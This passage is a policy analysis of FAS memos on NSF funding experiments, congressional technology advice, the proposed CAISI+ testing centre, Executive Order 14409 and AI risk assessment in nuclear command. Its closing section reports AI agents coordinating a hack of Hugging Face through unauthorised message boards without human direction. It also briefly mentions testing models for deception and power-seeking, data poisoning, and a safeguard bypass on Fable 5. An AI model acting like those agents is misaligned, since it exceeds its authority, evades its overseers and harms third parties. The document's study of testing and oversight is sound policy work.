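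Correa calls the idea that NSF is diverting academic research funding "inaccurate". He says the money comes from the agency's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which Congress created in 2022 and encouraged to try new kinds of funding. Later reporting mostly supports him. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that grants fell mainly because the White House was withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a separate project, the Grand Research Challenges. The average annual cost of X-Labs would also be too small to explain a gap of that size.

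The evidence supports the claim that X-Labs did not cause most of the cuts, but universities may still have lost some money to them. TIP also funds university researchers, and money it spends on an X-Lab is not available for them. NSF declined to comment on Mervis's report, and Correa's essay gives no breakdown of TIP's budget.

Correa concedes more on accountability. Critics worry about giving labs so much independence while the administration seeks more political control over grants. He wants light checks that focus on results and let the public see what NSF funded and what it got. He finds the milestone payments and plans for managing intellectual property encouraging, but admits the details are still to come.

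The most important missing detail is who decides whether a lab has met its milestones. NSF had no permanent director when the programme launched, and in April 2026 the administration had removed the entire board that oversaw the agency's funding decisions. Correa does not explain who would stop NSF from being too generous to a favoured lab or too harsh on an unpopular one.

### Three ways for government to experiment

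In the August conversation, Correa described three kinds of experiment. In the first, someone outside government takes the early risk, and an agency adopts what works. FROs are his main example. Seemay Chou, co-founder of the research company Arcadia Science, described another such experiment. Arcadia does not let its scientists publish in journals and lists authors alphabetically, which Chou said made people work more as a team. Chou thought philanthropy or public-private partnerships should try such experiments first, since government has to think about lasting infrastructure.

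The second kind is a unit inside government that tests how government works. Correa mentioned a metascience unit at NSF, which would study how best to fund and organise research. In October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding proposals. NSF linked the office to a White House report on science, and there is no sign that Correa's remarks influenced the decision.

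For the third kind, an agency would give talented people the authority to shape a whole field and remove whatever is holding it back. Correa said federal research institutions are not organised this way and would need to staff differently. He saw an opening in 2027, when Congress is due to revisit NSF's legal mandate through reauthorisation. He also suggested a charitable foundation for NSF, like the Department of Energy's, and an outside group to press NSF for evidence of results.

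Loren DeJonge Schulman, FAS's director of government capacity, was less confident that federal institutions could experiment like this, answering "maybe" and identifying talent as the final constraint. Temporary posts and civil service programmes bring scientists into government, but do not let them build the knowledge they need to change it. Agencies also tend to wait for applications, when they should employ people to find candidates.

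DeJonge Schulman said the US Digital Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had done reasonably well because they looked for legal powers that suited their work, including over pay, hiring speed and purchasing. Such arrangements proved fragile in 2025, when the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff.

Government staff also need working tools. DeJonge Schulman recalled technology experts who joined the government and waited three months for a working computer, and compared them to World Cup players on a concrete school pitch. DeJonge Schulman thinks a new leader cannot fix this alone, because experiments usually end when the leader leaves unless the administrative staff also support them.

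FAS had earlier requested a health department AI team and a state and local AI centre. In August 2026, it published a Day One memo, *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative*, on training for jobseekers, employees of small organisations and local public workers. The memo argues that a weekend course is not enough and that people need practice in choosing suitable tasks for AI, protecting data, testing the results and explaining where human judgement is still necessary.

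### Technical advice for Congress

Congress is also short of expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote in-depth studies of new technologies for lawmakers until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. FAS has kept the OTA's archive online for decades and has long followed attempts to revive the office. In 2010 FAS's *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* reported on Representative Rush Holt's request for $2.5 million to restart it, with a later budget of about $35 million.

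More recently, FAS has said that a proposed new office "will resurrect" the OTA. Another piece on its website argues that lawmakers who want to understand a technology's risks and rewards should not have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman". This applies especially to AI, because the companies that sell the most advanced models also know the most about them.

In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to revive the OTA, and Representative Mark Takano's office planned to reintroduce a bill, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, has drafted two alternatives. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a new congressional science and technology adviser's office to serve as a central source of help for members and committees. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet*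 (2026) instead proposes a permanent legal basis for the existing science and technology office in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. As of July 2026, no member had introduced either bill.

The GAO option looks easiest because GAO already has the staff. But they work in one office of a much larger agency, whereas the OTA answered to a board of senators and representatives divided equally between the parties.

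## Testing frontier models and AI in nuclear systems, 2025 to 2026

The executive branch needs independent technical advice on AI as much as Congress does. Its main source of that advice is CAISI, the NIST centre that tests commercial models. CAISI has a good reputation with companies but very little money. In 2025 and 2026 FAS published memos on who should test the most capable models, and on how the military should check AI before using it in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

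Two of these memos, both by fellows in the first group of FAS's AI safety programme, came out on June 11, 2025. Fellows work part-time for six months on a policy idea, and FAS provides mentors and introductions to officials. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt 2025) lists six fellows (Maria Dooling, Kateryna Halstead, Jam Kraprayoon, Christopher Maximos, Joe O'Brien and Matteo Pistillo) and six memos, but does not match them up. Kraprayoon and O'Brien had already written the early warning memo with a colleague at IAPS.

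### The CAISI+ proposal

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into a much larger body, "CAISI+", still within the Commerce Department. It argues that the government cannot depend on companies to report their own models' dangers when national security is at stake. Kraprayoon or O'Brien probably wrote the memo, since IAPS's summary of the plan, which has the same title, is in the first person plural.

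CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception or power-seeking. It would also fund and conduct research on keeping AI systems under human control. In an emergency, it would warn the President directly. Its director would by law be the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could also submit threat assessments to the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

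Some tests require a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have to host the model. Others use secret data, such as nuclear weapon designs. A computing site that held both would be a target for foreign spies, and the memo cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI lab could keep a determined state out. CAISI+ would therefore need a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to the highest security level on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Less sensitive tests could run on Energy Department computers.

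CAISI+ would need the site to host model weights safely. The site could be small, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The memo suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Security would take longer to arrange than the chips, so the memo calls for work on it to start at once.

The plan would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Congress would authorise it for five years, and the GAO would review it after three. If Congress provided too little money, a NIST foundation might make up some of the difference.

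The author also wanted the White House to study whether CAISI+ needed legal powers to obtain models for testing or to subpoena records after an incident. Such powers would help if a company refused to cooperate, but they might also make companies more guarded with a centre that has so far relied on goodwill. The same concern led ARI to choose NIST for its incident hub. The memo does not discuss this trade-off.

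### CAISI's money and influence since then

CAISI had about $10 million a year when the memo came out, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. For fiscal year 2026 Congress again allowed it up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress put the total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, called for at least $100 million.

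| Budget for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $10 million |
| Fiscal year 2026, with the loan | about $15 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal centre | $26 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| Sexton | at least $100 million |
| CAISI+ memo | $67–155 million, plus set-up |

The CAISI+ memo proposed that the centre reach full capacity by early 2027. By late 2026, the centre's funding was less than a quarter of the memo's lowest figure for running costs, and Congress had not settled the centre's 2027 budget. A stopgap funding law was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

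The case for more money became stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Institute for Progress described a hastily assembled White House task force and an impromptu meeting with bank chief executives. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other essential services, still had no access to the model weeks later.

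In May CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

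CAISI had less say in the decisions that mattered most to companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle for influence among people close to the President.

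By November the centre apparently had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The CAISI+ memo had also proposed a direct line to the White House, but one set out in law, with outside reviews and annual reports to Congress, protections that an informal arrangement lacks.

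### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role in judging frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service. The cybersecurity order requires officials to develop secret benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

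Companies are then asked to give the government up to 30 days with the model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Unlike the reporting rules in Biden's order, the scheme is voluntary and selects models by what they can do.

The benchmarks and the access scheme were due by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order provided no new money. The service, which advises Congress, warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also give attackers a new target.

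*Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, a memo FAS published later in 2026, argues mainly that the order gives the NSA two roles that should be separate. The agency writes the benchmarks with the Treasury, CISA and others, and its director alone decides whether a model meets them. The director has to consult other officials, but nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

The NSA could designate a harmless model, which would delay the developer and waste the government's effort, or miss a dangerous one, which could then reach the public before anyone had strengthened the defences. Developers also have less reason to volunteer because they cannot see the secret benchmarks or check that the NSA treats competitors alike.

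### Testing by outside laboratories

The memo proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) run the tests. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for a government sponsor. The memo suggests four with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

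When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the laboratories, and the developer would provide access directly. The laboratory would run the classified tests on an isolated system and keep full records. It would then report one of three results for each threshold: exceeded, not exceeded, or undetermined. The NSA director would make the final decision. Similarly, in FedRAMP, accredited assessors examine a cloud service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

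The memo's rough estimate is $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $1.3 million at the low end of both ranges and $1.7 million at the high end. Other combinations of cost and number of evaluations give between $0.7 million and $3.3 million each. These per-evaluation figures exclude the first-year spending on facilities.

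The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, including 20 to 30 for the evaluations themselves. Evaluating each model would take about one staff-year, or roughly a dozen people working full-time for the 30 days. The annual total is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such laboratories.

The author passes over CAISI on the grounds that it has too little money and staff to test enough models within 30 days and is not one of the national security agencies to which the order gives authority. The first reason is weak, because $20–50 million a year would more than double CAISI's budget. The second is more convincing, because Lincoln Laboratory can start classified work without the new facilities CAISI would need, although the CAISI+ plan would have supplied those facilities.

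The laboratories would be independent of AI companies, which could not pay them. Their independence from the NSA is less clear, because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which would sponsor the laboratories, fund the tests and receive the reports. The author concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that a separate written record would improve on the present arrangement. The GAO has criticised oversight and noncompetitive contracts at FFRDCs. The author treats these as management problems that do not affect the quality of the science.

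The NSA would also keep both roles to which the author objects, helping to set the benchmarks and making the decision. An FFRDC could show that a model had passed or failed a test, but could not replace a bad test. The director would find it harder to ignore a detailed report than an internal opinion, but since the report would be classified, neither the public nor the developer's competitors would know if the director ignored it.

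Delay is another concern. The author calls the extra time manageable because the contracts already exist, but gives no timetable. The 30 days would have to cover assigning the work, setting up access, running the tests, writing the report and reaching a decision, or the developer would have to wait longer. The author questions whether CAISI could work that fast, but does not show that a laboratory could.

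### Who gets early access

The memo's second recommendation concerns the trusted partners, for whom the order sets no qualifications. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, so officials could favour companies they already know. CISA had this problem with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021 mostly with large firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It never published clear membership criteria, so CISA's own advisers asked for some.

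NIST would write public criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA and inviting comments. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model safe, and logs of how it used the model. Its commercial gain would have to be proportionate to the public benefit. A business relationship with the developer would not count in its favour. The proposal puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus under $1 million a year for later revisions.

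This reform is the cheaper and easier of the two to carry out, since NIST already writes public standards. It might help small utilities less than the author hopes, because they are the least likely to have the security the criteria would require. NIST would also need a way to compare a company's profit with a benefit to the public.

### Voluntary testing and its critics

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a voluntary review could become something companies felt obliged to accept. Refusal began to look risky on June 12, ten days after the order, when the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining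 what had changed.

Sexton proposes mandatory vetting before release, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or by licensed private auditors. The auditors would know the industry, but they would be paid by the companies they audited. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) avoid that conflict of interest, but the FAS memo leaves the whole process voluntary. Better testing would therefore assess participating companies more fairly but would not affect those that declined to take part.

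Other critics focused on secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and outsiders can review its records. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also from Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers could tell whether they faced review. This would complement the FAS proposal, under which developers would not know the threshold. There is no public sign that the administration has adopted either of the FAS memo's recommendations.

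### AI in nuclear command

The other June 2025 memo, FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, concerns AI that the military itself might use. Its author is probably Dooling, the only one of the six fellows to list nuclear security as an interest. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network that detects an attack, alerts the president and carries orders to the forces. It has more than 200 components, and the United States is modernising it as part of a nuclear programme expected to cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years.

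Simple forms of AI already help process data from early-warning sensors. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that directs US nuclear forces, said the command was exploring AI to help with decisions, but called for research on the risks. Faster analysis of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time to think. But AI that could track another country's missiles or submarines might give that country a reason to build more weapons, if it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

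The memo concentrates on three technical problems. A generative model can confidently present false information. Operators may trust a machine too much, which is known as automation bias. Attackers can tamper with a model's training data or feed it inputs designed to mislead it, and large models are so opaque that nobody may notice.

Congress has addressed only part of this. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president could follow that rule and still act on a false alarm. For example, software that combines readings from several sensors could wrongly report a missile attack. Officers who have learned to trust the software might pass on the warning, and the president would have only minutes to make a decision based on its error.

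Participants at an FAS workshop in February 2025 raised the same concern. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records their discussion of research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Some feared that operators would lose the skills to take over if the system failed. Others thought AI might correct human biases. The 30 participants also noted that AI meant to give leaders more time could instead push them to decide faster.

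The fellow's proposed framework would test for each problem under realistic conditions. Evaluators would measure how often a model invented information when given data like those it would handle in use. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on both the software and the people relying on it. This is a good design, because a model that does well when tested alone may still mislead an exhausted officer.

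Five defence and nuclear offices would write the framework. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would apply it. The AI office and the research agency DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials approve requirements for nuclear weapons and settle trade-offs. The council's members know warheads and delivery systems well, but none is there to represent AI expertise. If full membership proved difficult, the two agencies could sit on a subcommittee, which the council can create.

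The memo doesn't estimate costs or set a pass mark. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch as the pass mark. With a numerical limit, officials could no longer treat human oversight as sufficient, but they would struggle to show that a system met the limit, because there is no record of accidental launches from which to calculate the odds. The workshop report makes the more practical suggestion of first asking whether a change in doctrine or a simpler upgrade could achieve the same benefit with less risk.

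Some defence analysts want AI to do more. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* suggests that models could help planners judge how far to take a war with China without provoking a nuclear response. Participants in FAS's workshop considered predicting an adversary's behaviour one of the riskier uses. They preferred tasks such as maintenance, where there is plenty of real data and a human has time to check the answer. The use Heritage proposes would be among the hardest to test, because there is no data from a nuclear war between the United States and China.

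AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, and that the real dangers include arms racing and miscalculation. If so, testing how AI affects human judgement is more useful than another promise to keep humans in charge.

The administration's closest response is a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It sets this general standard but doesn't require the specific nuclear tests the fellow wanted. There is no public sign that the Nuclear Weapons Council has added AI members.

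### The Nexus Project and the 2026 fellows

The February 2025 workshop was the first event in FAS's AI x Global Risk Nexus Project, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported with its 2024 grant. The project examined how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks and military decisions, and looked for practical ways to reduce the danger. FAS's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* lists six workshop papers, including one on artificial general intelligence, and a final report, *Converging Risks*, from May 2026. More than 300 people attended the workshops.

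FLI was a partner as well as a funder, but the report on the nuclear workshop attributes its views to the authors alone. The participants knew of no agreed US method for deciding which uses of AI in NC3 were safe, so the report's caution about AI also has a basis independent of FLI's outlook.

Angela Kellett of FAS explained the project's main conclusion in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026). Kellett, who began in nuclear nonproliferation, argued that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. The final report therefore covers how AI affects threats, weaknesses in existing systems and the consequences if something goes wrong.

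One advantage of this approach is that officials don't have to agree about AI's future. FAS's briefing book for the project, *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), points out that people who see AI as hype, as a normal technology or as a path to superintelligence will want very different policies. All three groups could support better checks on early-warning software.

The approach fits nuclear command better than it fits some of the risks in the CAISI+ memo, such as a model that deceives its testers or seeks power. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, which announced its latest AI safety fellows on October 26, 2026, gives a more recent example. In it, Clara Langevin described how hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face through message boards that nobody had authorised. Hacking is an old risk, but these agents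 acted without instructions from a human attacker.

More than 3,700 people had applied for the fellowship. The fellows will work on subjects including government evaluation of frontier models, protection against biological threats, and training people to keep AI systems safe. Langevin wrote that no single proposal could cover all the risks, and called for credible testing, safeguards against misuse and talks with rival countries.
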